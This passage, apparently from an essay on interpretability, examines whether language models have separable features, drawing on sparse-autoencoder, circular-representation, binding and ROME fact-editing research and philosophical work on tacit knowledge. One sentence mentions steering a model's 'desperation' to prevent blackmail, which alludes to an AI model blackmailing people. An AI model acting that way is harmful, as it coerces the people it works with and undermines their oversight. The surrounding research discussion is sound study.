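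The principle concerns rules, so a feature's effect can still vary. In the algorithm that checks whether a price is between $2 and $5, the variable for the upper limit makes no difference when the price is $1, because the answer is "no" either way. If we set the variable for the lower limit to true, the upper-limit variable decides the answer. This changes the upper-limit variable's effect without changing the rule that combines the two variables. No network that combines information could pass a test that counted every such change as interference.

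Miller and colleagues use the principle to argue for nearly perpendicular features, and they prove a limit on the side effects of an intervention. They assume that the model reads each feature with a dot product and turns the readings into output probabilities through a linear map and the exponential formula that Park and colleagues use. A push of size δ along one feature then adds to the maximum expected error an amount proportional to

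δ² × (the sum of its squared overlaps with all other features).

When the two directions have a cosine of 0.3 and the push is 5, this is 25 × 0.09 = 2.25, the square of the 1.5 shift. Less overlap gives a better guarantee, but only if the readout is linear. The proof does not cover features in middle layers, so the case for intervening there depends on experiments.

Their autoencoder had 65,536 latents in 2,304 dimensions, so the overlaps couldn't all be zero. A standard result that they cite implies that a latent's squared overlaps with all the others must add up to at least 27 on average. The typical overlap is therefore at least 0.02, so a push of 5 would typically shift each of the other readings by about 0.1.

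The team trained the autoencoder further on maths word problems, with a penalty on overlap between latents. They then inserted it after layer 13 of Gemma 2 2B, so that everything the later layers received passed through it, and trained the language model to work with it. They compared a version without the penalty and three with increasingly strong penalties.

To test isolation, the researchers found 12 latents for men's first names and chose 30 maths problems about men. Whenever the latent for the name in the problem was active, they switched it off and switched on the latent for another name. With the strongest penalty, the new name appeared in 74.9% of answers, compared with 62.2% without a penalty, and the model solved about as many problems. They also replaced the latent for "Mike" with one that responded to text about aquariums. The model then wrote about Aquaman and still correctly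 calculated how many pages he wrote in a year. The new latent's effect evidently depended on the context, since the problem was about a man who writes letters.

The penalty clearly made it easier to insert a name, but the evidence that it reduced side effects is weaker. Miller and colleagues measured how much of the original answer's wording survived in the new answer, on a scale from 0 to 1. The score was 0.773 with the strongest penalty and 0.763 without one, but 0.746 and 0.730 with the two weaker penalties. A measure of how much the active latents changed also improved slightly with the strongest penalty and got worse with the weaker ones.

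As Miller and colleagues acknowledge, correct arithmetic is not a demanding test of isolation either, because a person's name doesn't affect the answer to a maths problem. They also retrained the language model around the autoencoder, so their results show that training can make some features easier to change, but not that the original Gemma had such features.

### Recombining countries and questions

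If a model represents "China" and "capital city" separately, we should be able to replace either or both and predict the model's answer. Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Sparse Feature Coactivation Reveals Causal Semantic Modules in Large Language Models*, using Gemma 2 2B and pretrained autoencoders for every layer. They linked latents in neighbouring layers whose activity rose and fell together over a prompt, and removed latents active on more than 1% of text. They treated the remaining connected groups, which they call components, as candidate representations of concepts such as "China" and relations such as "capital city".

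When the model had to name China's capital, switching off the China component and strengthening the Nigeria component changed its answer to "Abuja". Replacing the "capital city" component with the "language" component instead changed the answer to "Chinese". Both replacements together produced "English", Nigeria's official language. The table shows how often such changes produced the predicted answer.

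| Task | Concept replaced | Relation replaced | Both replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts about countries | 96% | 93% | 90% |
| Translating words | 75% | 98% | 64% |
| Changing verbs (past tense, synonym and so on) | 48% | 23% | 19% |

For countries, the double replacement worked about as often as we'd expect if the two replacements succeeded independently, since 96% of 93% is 89%. This is good evidence that the components for countries and relations can combine freely. For translation, the same calculation gives about 74%, so the replacements seem to have interfered with each other somewhat. The verb components separated badly. When the team tried to get the past tense of "sink", the model sometimes produced "sought" or "slid", so the component may have represented words starting with S.

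The team also switched off components and asked the model unrelated questions that it had previously answered correctly. This is close to the test in Henry's story, except that the loss lasted only one run.

| Components switched off | Country facts correct | Translations correct | Verb changes correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country facts | 100% | 93% | 100% |
| Translation | 100% | 83% | 100% |
| Verb changes | 73% | 64% | 63% |

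Removing a country's components didn't impair the model's answers about other countries and facts. Removing verb components impaired every task, so the researchers hadn't found parts for verbs that they could remove individually. They only tested switching components off, and strengthening a component might have other side effects.

The components were also groups of latents. When Deng and colleagues changed only the most influential latent for each country or relation, the success rates for country facts fell to 83%, 83% and 75%. The group may therefore be a better candidate for a feature than any latent in it. But the researchers chose and combined components by hand, partly according to whether changing them gave sensible answers. They also tested the components with differently worded prompts, so the success rates aren't simply a product of this choice. Still, a group chosen because it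 works well is weak evidence that it functions as a unit in the model.

### How much side effect is acceptable

Some side effects are to be expected in a network with overlapping features. How large a side effect is acceptable depends on what the change is for. The shift of 1.5 in the two-feature example would be harmless if later layers responded only to whether the second reading was above 1, because it already was, but it would matter a great deal if the threshold were 2. Someone who wants a model to talk about another city can accept a few wrong time zones, but even a modest drop in nervousness could matter to someone trying to prevent blackmail by lowering the model's desperation.

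An average can hide a large side effect on one attribute. A city in RAVEL has five attributes besides the target, so an Isolation score of 0.8 could mean that each of the five changes 20% of the time, or that one always changes and the other four never do. In the second case, the feature is separable from four attributes and completely entangled with the fifth. Huang and colleagues' results for individual pairs of attributes are therefore more informative than the overall ranking. Under ordinary DAS, for instance, changing the continent also changed the time zone 62% of the time.

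Some of these changes are what a well-informed model should produce. If Paris were in Japan, it would also be in Asia. Country and continent are not causally separable in Park and colleagues' sense, because a city cannot be in both Japan and Europe. RAVEL still counts it as a failure when moving Paris to Japan also moves it to Asia. This is reasonable for testing whether the model stores the two attributes separately, but it penalizes a model that correctly infers the continent from the country. The same problem arises when researchers edit facts stored in a model's weights.

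Country and language are a less clear case. Paris could be in Japan and still speak French, but a model that has learned which languages go with which countries could reasonably infer Japanese. To distinguish this inference from direct interference with the language feature, a researcher could state in the prompt that the people of Paris still speak French. If the answer stays "French" after the intervention changes the country, the earlier side effect was probably an inference that the model could override. If it still switches to "Japanese", the intervention has probably changed the representation of language directly.

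A city's latitude doesn't determine its longitude, and Huang and colleagues chose the pair partly because the two are only weakly correlated. The methods' failure to separate them is therefore better evidence of real entanglement than the failure to separate country and language. But latitude and longitude are numbers of the same kind, so the methods may have found a feature for coordinates in general.

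## What if a representation is not a single direction?

If Llama 2 stores a city's latitude and longitude in one feature, that feature must be at least a plane, because a single direction gives only one number and a position on a map takes two. Linear probes and sparse autoencoders look for directions, so they would tend to find only pieces of the feature. Even if those pieces could not change separately, the plane as a whole could still be separable from everything else, so their dependence on each other would not show that the network has no discrete representation there.

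### The linear representation hypothesis

The linear representation hypothesis is the idea that features are directions. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, divide it into two claims. The first is that every feature lies along a line, so a single number gives its strength. The second is that an activation is a sum of a few features from a very large set. Sparse autoencoders are based on this second claim, and Engels and colleagues dispute only the first.

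A more ambitious claim often accompanies these two. According to the strong feature hypothesis, the whole computation consists of such features acting on one another, and each has a meaning that a person could understand. A complete list of features would then fully describe the model, and we could search it for dangerous tendencies. Finding millions of directions shows that networks store many things as directions, but it doesn't establish that they store everything that way.

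We have two good reasons to doubt the stronger claim. First, some variables have a meaning only within a computation. A program that repeats a step ten times needs a counter, but the counter corresponds to nothing in the program's input or output. If a network had such a variable, we would struggle to identify it from the texts that activate it. Second, a system can have knowledge without having a feature for it. A chess program may prefer a move because it searched 200 moves ahead and found better positions on average. It stores the preference but may not store a reason for it. The philosopher Daniel Dennett calls such knowledge tacit. Some knowledge probably has to be tacit, because a player who chooses a move by consulting an inner chessboard still needs some way to choose the move on that board.

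Defenders of the hypothesis that features are directions can widen the word "feature" to include planes, curves and any other structure researchers find, but then the hypothesis rules out very little. They can also reply that the missing features exist but are hard for people to understand. That reply is difficult to test, though a structure that clearly did a job in the network and was not a direction would count against the original claim. There is reason to expect a direction where a network makes a yes-or-no decision by dividing activation space with a flat boundary, because exactly one direction is perpendicular to that boundary. Where the network makes no such decision about a property, there is less reason to expect the property to lie along a line.

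The argument from tacit knowledge is about what a list of features would leave out. The features on the list could still be discrete.

### Days and months on a circle

Engels and colleagues distinguish a feature that really has several dimensions from several simpler features grouped together. They call a feature reducible if some rotation and shift splits it into two parts that are either statistically independent or never active at the same time, and irreducible otherwise. Latitude and longitude are their example of independent parts, and breeds of dog are their example of parts that don't occur together.

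Suppose a network placed the four seasons at (1, 1), (1, −1), (−1, −1) and (−1, 1), and all four were equally common. Knowing one coordinate wouldn't help us predict the other, so the square would be two independent features. The seven days of the week, spaced evenly around a circle, can't be split this way. If two coordinates are independent, every value of one must occur with every value of the other, so the points form a complete grid. A line crosses a circle at most twice, so each row and column of a grid on a circle has at most two points, and the whole grid has at most four.

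Real activations are noisy, so Engels and colleagues use two scores. The first is the lowest mutual information between the two coordinates across all rotations. If it is high, the coordinates depend on each other in every rotation. The second is the largest share of points that fits inside a narrow band around a line, which is high when the feature is actually a mixture.

To find candidates, they grouped autoencoder latents with similar directions. Rebuilding a circle from very few latents would require several to be active at once, so the sparsity penalty favours many latents that each cover part of the circle. Among 1,000 groups in GPT-2, the groups for days of the week, months and years of the twentieth century ranked 9th, 28th and 15th on a combination of the two scores. Each group formed a circle, with its days, months or years in the right order. The days and months also formed circles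 in Mistral 7B.

The researchers then asked questions such as "Four months from January is". Llama 3 8B answered 143 of 144 correctly, Mistral 7B answered 125, and GPT-2 answered 10, where guessing would give about 12. A model can therefore have a circle of months that we can decode but that the model doesn't use for this arithmetic.

In Mistral and Llama, they moved the representation of one day or month to another's place on the circle and set everything else in that activation to its average over all the questions. In early layers, this changed the answer nearly as much as replacing the whole activation did. When they tried points inside and outside the circle in Mistral, the angle seemed to determine which day the model used. The result does not depend on one way of finding the plane, since the plane found with the autoencoder worked almost as well as one fitted to the task. The autoencoder's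 plane worked much better than the fitted one when both were found in layer 8 and used in layer 6.

This is good evidence that the models use the circle, but it doesn't test whether the circle is separable, because averaging the rest of the activation removes whatever the change might have disturbed. A better test would change Monday to Thursday on the circle, leave the rest of the activation as it was, and ask the model about something else in the text.

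Engels and colleagues acknowledge that their definition is statistical and doesn't rely on interventions. It would treat latitude and longitude as two features if they vary independently. But things that vary independently in the world can still share a representation in the network. Huang and colleagues found that they could not change either latitude or longitude in Llama 2 without changing the other.

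An irreducible feature can also be discrete. If the plane that holds the circle of days is perpendicular to the other features, we can change Monday to Thursday without changing their readings, as we could with a single direction. Engels and colleagues propose a revised account of superposition in which an activation is a sum of features that may each have a few dimensions and that lie in nearly perpendicular subspaces. On this account, Monday and Thursday are two values of one feature. A feature with only one dimension can still fail to be separable, as in the example where desperation overlapped with fear.

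Later work weakens the case that the circle of months is the basic unit of calendar arithmetic. *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (Todd, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) builds on a finding by Feucht and colleagues that Llama 3.1 8B answers calendar questions with the features it uses for ordinary addition. For "four months after June", the model adds 4 to 6, using circles with periods such as 2, 5 and 10. On the circle with period 10, the numbers 3 and 13 share a position. This finding may be compatible with that of Engels and colleagues, because they intervened where the model reads the month, whereas the addition happens at the end of the question, around layer 18.

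The model was always right when the sum was 12 or less, but only 36.3% of its answers were right when the questions included sums up to 96. Todd and colleagues trained a small set of additional weights to make the circles for the month and the number more regular, without training on the answers. Accuracy rose to 73.3%, slightly above the 71.9% from ordinary training. But when they copied the improved circles into the original model, accuracy only reached 37.3%. Training had evidently changed something else that affected accuracy, so these circles are not the whole mechanism.

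### A curve that counts characters

Many documents break their lines at a fixed width. To predict a line break in such a document, a language model must track how many characters the line already has, although it receives tokens rather than characters. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026; first published by Anthropic in October 2025) examines how Claude 3.5 Haiku does this.

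When the researchers averaged the activations for each character count from 1 to 150, the averages lay on a twisting curve, and six dimensions captured 95% of the variation among them. A linear probe still explained 98.5% of the variance in the count, so an accurate linear probe does not show that a representation is a single direction.

A straight line would be less useful to the model. To keep 150 counts far enough apart, the model would need a far longer vector for 150 than for 1. A straight line also makes it hard to compare the character count with the width of the line of text. Attention heads compare vectors using dot products, which for single numbers means multiplying them. With a width of 50, counts of 40, 50 and 60 give 2,000, 2,500 and 3,000, so the product doesn't peak when the count reaches the width. For points on a circle, the dot product depends on the angle between them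 and is largest when they match. If the head first rotates one set of points, the dot product peaks a few characters before the line of text is full. Gurnee and colleagues found several heads that do something like this with different offsets. One head alone could not distinguish 5 remaining characters from 17, but the heads' combined output could.

The researchers' dictionary represented the curve with ten latents. Each was active over a range of counts, such as 35 to 55 or 45 to 65, and usually two or three neighbours were active together. If one latent alone means 45 and the next alone means 55, equal activity in both means roughly 50, and switching one off changes the count rather than removing a separate item. The latents mark positions along the curve. Similar ones appeared in dictionaries of other sizes, so these positions aren't arbitrary, but the curve is a better candidate for the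 network's own unit.

The curve is also a good candidate for a discrete feature. Removing its subspace from an early layer made predictions much worse when the next token was a line break, and had little effect otherwise. Changing the count within only the six dimensions of that subspace changed whether the model broke the line. This is better evidence of separability than the experiments with days and months, because the rest of the activation stayed the same. Averages over all other tokens could still hide damage to a rare feature. Gurnee and colleagues warn that a subspace like this can hold other features in superposition, though they think this is less likely here because the count is active so often.

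They regard the latents and the curve as two descriptions of the same thing. The curve is simpler, but finding it requires knowing which variable to plot. The team first tried probes and patching without much success, because it was looking for quantities that the model did not represent cleanly. It then used the latents to identify the right quantities. T-Tech's *chasing the counting manifold in open llms* found latents with similar responses in openly available models, but their automatic labels often didn't reflect their role in counting.

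### Latents that are active together

Clarke, Bhatnagar and Bloom looked for such groups without choosing a variable first. For each pair of latents in GPT-2 and Gemma-2-2b, they divided the number of tokens on which both were active by the number on which at least one was. They then dropped the links between pairs with low ratios and examined the groups that remained.

One group of latents in Gemma responded to "of" in phrases about quantity. A central latent was active in every case, while others distinguished "one of", "some of" and "all of". The "some of" latent was more active than the "all of" latent for "many of" and less active for "almost all of". Their relative activation therefore tracked a quantity that neither latent represented alone. Another group, in GPT-2, distinguished uses of "how". Phrases that could be either a question or a statement activated the latents for both readings.

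In GPT-2, a group of latents for days of the week had one latent for each day and an eighth that looked like a second latent for Tuesday. When the eighth was active together with any day's latent, the pair indicated that no space came before the word. A label based only on the eighth latent's strongest examples would have missed this.

The latent for a missing space can be active with any day, so the day and the spacing may well be separable features. The latents for "some of" and "all of" look more like two ends of a scale, which the model might treat as one feature. To find out, we would have to change the latents and observe the effects, because the evidence here only shows when they are active.

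The groups may also depend on the autoencoder. They became smaller and less common in larger dictionaries, and most latents remained interpretable individually. Larger dictionaries may need fewer such groups because, as with the blue squares, they have room for latents that represent whole combinations. The latents for "of" also divided the cases more sharply in a sparser autoencoder, with 22 active latents per token, than in one with about 80. Like the differences between training runs, these results cast doubt on treating each latent as a unit.

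### Who did what to whom

A list of active features can leave out how they are related. Wattenberg and Viégas (2024), in *Relational Composition in Neural Networks*, give the example of a duck perched on a capybara. If the network adds a vector for "duck" to one for "capybara", it gets the same sum when the capybara is perched on the duck. To distinguish the two scenes, the network also needs to record which animal is on top, which researchers call binding.

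Smolensky proposed a method in 1990, the same year that Ramsey, Stich and Garon published their argument. It binds each filler, such as "duck", to a role, such as "rider", by multiplying every number in one vector by every number in the other. The result is called a tensor product, written ⊗. Suppose the vectors are

duck = (2, 1), capybara = (1, 3), rider = (0.6, 0.8), carrier = (0.8, −0.6).

The scene with the duck on top is then a grid of four numbers:

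| | Row 1 | Row 2 |
|---|---|---|
| duck ⊗ rider | 1.2, 1.6 | 0.6, 0.8 |
| capybara ⊗ carrier | 0.8, −0.6 | 2.4, −1.8 |
| Sum | 2, 1 | 3, −1 |

To find the rider, we take the dot product of each row of the sum with the rider vector:

2 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2 and 3 × 0.6 − 1 × 0.8 = 1.

This gives (2, 1), the duck, and the carrier vector gives (1, 3), the capybara. If the animals swap places, the grid becomes (2.2, −0.4) and (2.6, 1.8), so the two scenes no longer look the same.

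To put a capybara on top of another capybara, we subtract duck ⊗ rider and add capybara ⊗ rider, which gives the rows (1.4, 0.2) and (4.2, 0.6). All four numbers have changed, but multiplying the rows by the carrier vector still gives exactly (1, 3). Each number helps store both animals, but we can replace one animal without affecting the other. This is the kind of hidden code that Ramsey and colleagues admitted would undermine their case. The code requires linearly independent role vectors, meaning that none is a weighted sum of the others. With more roles than dimensions, the roles would interfere with one another.

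It is less clear whether language models use such a code. *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (Zhang and McCoy, 2026) argues that such a code would explain why several current methods work. A linear probe for the subject of a sentence would recover the filler of the subject role, as the dot products recovered the rider. A latent could stand for a filler in a role, such as "actor as subject". Patching from one sentence to another would replace the filler.

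They tested this on sentences of the form "the actor will see the chef", with 77 occupations and five verbs. They trained a formula that binds each word to its role, adds up the results and maps the sum into the model's activation space. It explained over 90% of the variance in the activations of three models that turn sentences into vectors, and over 60% in three language models. Probes built from the formula were about as accurate as ordinary trained probes. When they applied the change that the formula predicted patching would make, it affected the language models' answers almost exactly as real patching did.

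The close match is weaker evidence for binding than it seems. There are only 82 words and three roles, and in the patching experiments the formula had 128 numbers for each filler and four for each role, enough to give every word in every role its own unrelated direction. An ordinary sum of such directions would fit just as well, even if "actor as subject" had nothing in common with "actor as object". Better evidence comes from an exploratory test in which the formula also worked for combinations of words and roles that Zhang and McCoy had left out of its training. This suggests that the models represent a word in related ways across roles. However, Zhang and McCoy chose the roles by hand, and every sentence had the same structure. Wattenberg and Viégas describe the earlier evidence for tensor products in real networks as mixed.

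They discuss other ways to bind, which would cause different problems for someone looking for discrete features. A network could apply one transformation to the first item's vector and another to the second's. An autoencoder might then find two latents for "duck", one for each position. If the concept were toxic content and a researcher removed only one latent, the other could still affect the output. Each latent might be separable, but neither would be the model's whole representation of the concept.

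A network could also attach matching tags to tokens that belong together, as a database links records with a shared ID number. Wattenberg and Viégas cite evidence that some language models do this. The tags could be arbitrary, as long as different pairs get different ones, so a search for directions with a stable meaning might miss them. Swapping one tag might change only which things the model treats as belonging together. Such a tag would be discrete and would affect the output, but it would have no meaning by itself.

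## Do discrete features amount to discrete knowledge or beliefs?

A network could have separable features for Paris, France and capital cities without having a separate record that Paris is the capital of France. Ramsey and colleagues denied that distributed networks contain records of that kind. A belief lasts, and its content is a proposition, which can be true or false. Researchers find features in temporary activations, and most features stand for things or properties, such as a bridge or a language.

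Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, explains that a list of active concepts isn't enough to identify what a model believes. If "kill" and "humans" are both active, the model may be representing "kill humans" or "don't kill humans". Even if we know the proposition, we also need to know the model's propositional attitude, which is how it relates to the proposition, such as by believing or desiring it. A model that represents a war may believe that the war has happened or may have it as a goal.

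Chalmers expects a network to encode momentary attitudes in its activations and lasting ones in its weights. Henry lost a lasting belief when he forgot where his keys were, so testing a language model for the same kind of loss requires changing its weights.

### Changing one fact in the weights

Budding's *What Do Large Language Models Know?* (2025) examines a well-known attempt by Meng and colleagues (2022) to do this. They first tried to find where the language model GPT-J stores a fact. They gave it the text "The Eiffel Tower is in" and corrupted its activations until it no longer answered "Paris". They then restored the original activations a few at a time, which is a form of patching. Restoring MLP activations in the middle layers did much to bring the answer back.

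Meng and colleagues suggested that these MLPs work as a key-value memory. The key is the activation pattern for a subject, such as the Eiffel Tower, and the value is what the MLP adds about it, such as its location. Their method, rank-one model editing (ROME), changes the weights of one MLP so that the key at the last token of the name, "Tower", retrieves a value for Rome.

A made-up layer shows how such an edit works and why it can have side effects. Suppose the layer receives a key with two numbers, k₁ and k₂, and computes a score for each city:

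Paris = k₁ + 0.5 × k₂, Rome = 0.

The Eiffel Tower has the key (1, 0) and the Louvre has the key (0.6, 0.8). Both get a score of 1 for Paris. The simplest way to move the Eiffel Tower is to lower the Paris weight on k₁ by 1 and raise the Rome weight on k₁ by 1:

Paris = 0.5 × k₂, Rome = k₁.

The Eiffel Tower now scores 0 for Paris and 1 for Rome. But the Louvre's scores have also changed, to 0.4 for Paris and 0.6 for Rome. The dot product of the two keys is 0.6, so the Louvre received 60% of the change meant for the Eiffel Tower.

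A more careful edit avoids this:

Paris = 1.25 × k₂, Rome = k₁ − 0.75 × k₂.

The Eiffel Tower still moves to Rome, and the Louvre keeps its scores of 1 for Paris and 0 for Rome. But a third Paris landmark, with the key (0.8, −0.6), goes from 0.5 for Paris and 0 for Rome to −0.75 for Paris and 1.25 for Rome. With two-number keys, the edit can protect only one other landmark. A real layer has far more dimensions, but it may also have far more facts to protect.

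Meng and colleagues measured whether an edit carried over to other wordings of the same fact (generalisation) and whether it left unrelated facts unchanged (specificity). Budding describes generalisation as high and specificity as relatively high, but neither was perfect, so an edit could fail on a new wording or change an unrelated fact.

Some of the changes elsewhere were desirable. After an edit that moved the Eiffel Tower to Berlin, the model wrote that people pass the Brandenburg Gate on their way to it. Like Egan's example of the unplugged phone, this follows from the altered fact. But we would also expect it if the edit had only made the model associate the tower with everything to do with Berlin. We could distinguish these explanations by asking the model about things the move should not affect, such as the nationality of the tower's designer.

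Chalmers reports later criticism that the edits are fragile. An edited model that places the Eiffel Tower in Rome doesn't complete "Rome has a tower called" with "the Eiffel Tower". This may be because, as in the made-up layer, the edit changes what the key for the tower retrieves but doesn't affect the key for Rome. The method also handles "cheese" and "fromage" separately, though they mean the same thing.

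A person who learned that the Eiffel Tower was in Rome could normally use this information when thinking about either the tower or the city. The edited item works in only one direction, so it is more like an association than a belief. It could still be discrete, because we may be able to change a one-way association without changing others. But several separate associations might together function as what we would call one belief.

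Budding notes that Meng and colleagues' evidence comes from GPT-J, an early model, but thinks it reasonable to assume that newer models also store knowledge this way, since they perform better. That inference is weak because a model could answer more questions correctly either by storing facts more separately or by having more capacity to store them in overlapping form.

### Where the fact is and where the edit works

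Causal tracing, which restores activations to try to locate where a network stores a fact, is a poor guide to where an edit will work. Budding reports a 2023 finding by Hase and colleagues that edits in other places worked about as well, although we might expect edits to work best where the fact is stored.

Suppose one layer adds 3 to the score for "Paris" when the text mentions the Eiffel Tower. An experimenter then changes only a later layer, so that it adds 5 to the score for "Rome". The model now answers "Rome", although the fact about Paris is still in the earlier layer.

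The example also shows that an edit can succeed without erasing the old fact from the model. The edit may only have outweighed the old fact's effect on the output, and if we undid the change to the later layer, the model would answer "Paris" again. Henry, by contrast, no longer had the belief about his keys. To show that a model had lost a fact, we would have to check that no other prompt or intervention could recover it.

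Budding suggests that a fact may be spread over several layers, since layers in neural networks often do similar jobs. The fact would then be harder to locate, but it could still be separable from others, like the scattered sentence in the word processor. Hase and colleagues' finding therefore counts more against the claim that a fact sits in one particular layer than against the claim that a fact is discrete.

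### Dallas, Texas, Austin

The Clouseau example requires knowing which facts a model used for a particular answer, and we would not know this even if we could remove each fact separately. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic addressed this kind of question with attribution graphs, which are diagrams of the features active on one prompt, with links showing how much each feature contributes to the others and to the answer.

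Grindrod (2026), in *Sparse Auto-Encoders and Holism about Large Language Models*, describes the graph for the prompt "The capital of the state that contains Dallas is". Features for capitals and states become active, then one for Texas, which makes the answer "Austin" more likely. The prompt doesn't mention Texas, so the graph suggests the model works out the state as an intermediate step.

None of these features stands for the fact that Austin is the capital of Texas. If that fact is in the graph, it is in the links through which the features for Texas and capitals raise the score for "Austin". Unlike in a semantic network, every node can be a discrete concept while the facts lie in the connections between nodes. Showing that the Texas feature is separable would therefore not show that the model's facts about Texas are separable.

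We can test whether the intermediate step matters by replacing the Texas feature with one for California. If the model uses this step, its answer should change to "Sacramento". But the model might also associate Dallas directly with Austin, perhaps because texts often mention the two cities together. Suppose the route through Texas adds 3 to the score for "Austin" and the direct association adds 2. Three runs would then give these results:

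| Intervention | Score for "Austin" | Score for "Sacramento" | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 0 | Austin |
| Replace Texas with California | 2 | 3 | Sacramento |
| Remove Texas | 2 | 0 | Austin |

The route through Texas supplied most of the original score, and a shortcut straight from Dallas to Austin supplied two-fifths. The replacement changes the answer exactly as predicted, so someone who ran only that test might miss the shortcut. Removing Texas leaves the answer unchanged, and that result alone might lead someone to conclude that the model had used only the shortcut.

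In this example, it is a clear fact that both routes contributed to the answer. We can divide the credit between them by size because the scores add. If a later layer responded only when both routes were active, we could not divide it this way.

The graph also depends on a substitute for the original model. Friedman and Duede (2026) explain in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior* that researchers build this "replacement model" by swapping parts of the original for cross-layer transcoders, which are trained to imitate what those parts do with their input while using far fewer active units. A graph of the replacement model is therefore a good account of the original only if the transcoders imitate it faithfully.

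A transcoder trained to imitate part of a model has to meet a stricter requirement than a new model trained to give the same final answers. But its training also rewards sparsity, which causes absorption in sparse autoencoders. If a transcoder's feature for Dallas absorbed the one for Texas, just as the latent for "short" absorbed "starts with S", the graph could show a direct link from Dallas to Austin even though the original model used Texas as an intermediate step. Researchers therefore need to repeat the interventions in the original model to check whether an apparent shortcut comes from the method.

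Friedman and Duede discuss a related case in which Claude writes a rhyming couplet. The model appears to settle on "hat" as the last word, yet the alternative "cat" continues to influence how it writes the line. One philosopher they discuss takes this as evidence that the model's plan is not a commitment in the way a human intention is. Friedman and Duede reply that people also keep a Plan B in mind and choose a Plan A that leaves it open. Either way, the example is a reason not to assume that only the option a model finally chooses affected its output.

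### Tacit knowledge

Budding offers an account of what a successful edit might show. It comes from the philosopher Martin Davies, who in 1990 described a kind of knowledge between explicit knowledge and mere conformity to a rule. A database has explicit knowledge if it contains the sentence "Paris is the capital of France" and looks it up. A system conforms to a rule if its behaviour fits the rule. A network that sorts cats from dogs conforms to a rule about pointed and floppy ears, but it may also conform to one about the shape of the pupils, and we can't tell from its behaviour on ordinary pictures which rule it uses.

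A system can conform to a rule without tacitly knowing it. On Davies's account, a system has tacit knowledge if its inputs and outputs have meaning, its inner workings are causally systematic, and related inputs share some property that sends them through the same process. Causal systematicity means that one mechanism inside the system is responsible for all the input-output pairs that share a pattern. For example, a single mechanism should produce "Paris" for every sentence that asks where the Eiffel Tower is. Davies calls such a mechanism a causal common factor.

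A network could answer questions about the Eiffel Tower equally well by using a shared representation of a fact or by memorising each sentence separately. We can distinguish the two by changing what the network uses to answer one question and checking its answers to related questions, which should also change only if they rely on the same representation.

| How the network stores the answers | Other questions about the Eiffel Tower | Questions about the Brandenburg Gate |
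|---|---|---|
| Each sentence separately | unchanged | unchanged |
| One common factor per fact | changed | unchanged |
| Several facts tangled together | changed | changed |

Budding argues that Meng and colleagues' results fit the middle row fairly well, since high generalisation suggests a common factor for each fact and high specificity suggests that different facts have different factors. Budding calls this evidence preliminary, mainly because the scores were imperfect and Hase and colleagues raised doubts about location.

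The middle row is also close to what Ramsey and colleagues denied. That row does not require each fact to have its own weights, because the careful edit to the made-up layer changed the layer's location for the Eiffel Tower but not for the Louvre, even though the two facts shared weights.

Davies thought that distributed networks could not have tacit knowledge. The word "coffee" produces different activation patterns in "drinking coffee" and "a cup of coffee", so he saw no shared property that would let the same mechanism process both. Budding replies that language models place similar inputs close together, and that this closeness can substitute for a shared property.

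Someone who replies this way probably concedes too much to Davies and explains too little. Two patterns can differ as wholes and still extend exactly the same distance along one direction, as the activations (3, 0, 3) and (0, 3, 3) did. If there is a direction for coffee, the patterns for both phrases can extend equally far along it. Closeness, by contrast, comes in degrees. Sentences about the Eiffel Tower may be close to sentences about other Paris landmarks, and closeness alone doesn't explain how the model answers them differently when it should.

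The account also helps answer an objection that the philosopher W. V. Quine raised against Chomsky's idea that speakers tacitly know grammatical rules. Many sets of rules fit the same behaviour, so Quine asked what could make one of them the set that guides a speaker. Experimenters can intervene on a language model to see which inputs it processes with the same mechanism. This rules out many sets of rules but can leave several, because different algorithms can respond alike to the same interventions.

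### Do features have meanings of their own?

Ramsey and colleagues required beliefs to have meanings that different people can share. Grindrod argues that language models fit holism, the view that words get their meanings from their relations to other words. If the meaning of every feature likewise depended on all the others, it might seem impossible to change one feature without changing the rest.

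These models place words with similar meanings close together. A word's exact position can't be its meaning, because another model may have a different number of dimensions. Grindrod defends the view that meaning depends on which words are near each other. On this view, two models capture the meaning of "king" in the same way to the extent that "king" has the same nearest neighbours in both.

Sparse autoencoders suggest a rival view, in which the meaning of "king" is made of features such as "male", "royal" and "leader". One argument for this view is that the active latents must be parts of the activation, because adding them up rebuilds it. Grindrod objects by comparing this to printing every English word on its own sheet and cutting each sheet into ten strips. We could rebuild many words from shared strips, but the strips would not be parts of the words' meanings.

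He adds an older problem from the philosopher Jerry Fodor. If "red" means "coloured" plus some other feature, it should be possible for something to have that other feature without being coloured, but nothing could. Features with varying strengths make the problem worse, because it is unclear what it would mean to make "royal" half as strong in "king".

Grindrod also looked at a random sample of 25 latents from Gemma 2 2B, which included ones labelled as being about salt, air conditioning systems and the keyword "namespace" in computer code. These don't look like basic ingredients of other meanings. He then examined the word "growing" in the phrase "growing grim about the mouth" from *Moby-Dick*, which he chose because few latents were active there. The most active latent, at 45% of its maximum activation, responded to forms of "grow". The others responded to words ending in "-ing", first-person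 text and verbs that involve the body. One latent therefore covered most of the word's meaning, and the others could add little.

The evidence from the random sample relies on automatic labels, which can be wrong, as the coffee and coffin example showed. If the labels are right, latents are not the ingredients of word meanings, but they could still be discrete. A feature for salt could be active or inactive on its own without being part of the meaning of any other word.

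Holism doesn't seriously threaten separability either. Strictly, removing the feature for salt would slightly change the meaning of every concept related to salt, because each would lose one of its relations. But the relations among the remaining features, and those features' effects on the output, could stay exactly the same. An experimenter changes the vehicle, so a holist can accept that vehicles are separable while denying that their contents are independent.

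Comparing neighbours may help answer Ramsey and colleagues' argument about meaning. They claimed that Networks A and B had nothing in common that would let a connectionist say both believed dogs have fur. If similar neighbours are enough, two networks can share a meaning without sharing any weights. However, this answer works better for words than for propositions. "Hot" and "cold" appear in many of the same contexts, and knowing their neighbours doesn't tell us whether a model takes "it is hot outside" to be true.

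Grindrod wants to treat features as points in a network of meanings, but he notes that infinitely many directions lie between any two. He relies on the intuition that nothing meaningful lies halfway between the features for salt and air conditioning. The intuition is plausible for his example but not for the curve that represents character counts, where points between two latents also represent counts. He allows that some meanings, such as the threshold for being "tall", may be continuous, in which case a list of discrete features would be incomplete even on his account.

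### Logging a model's thoughts

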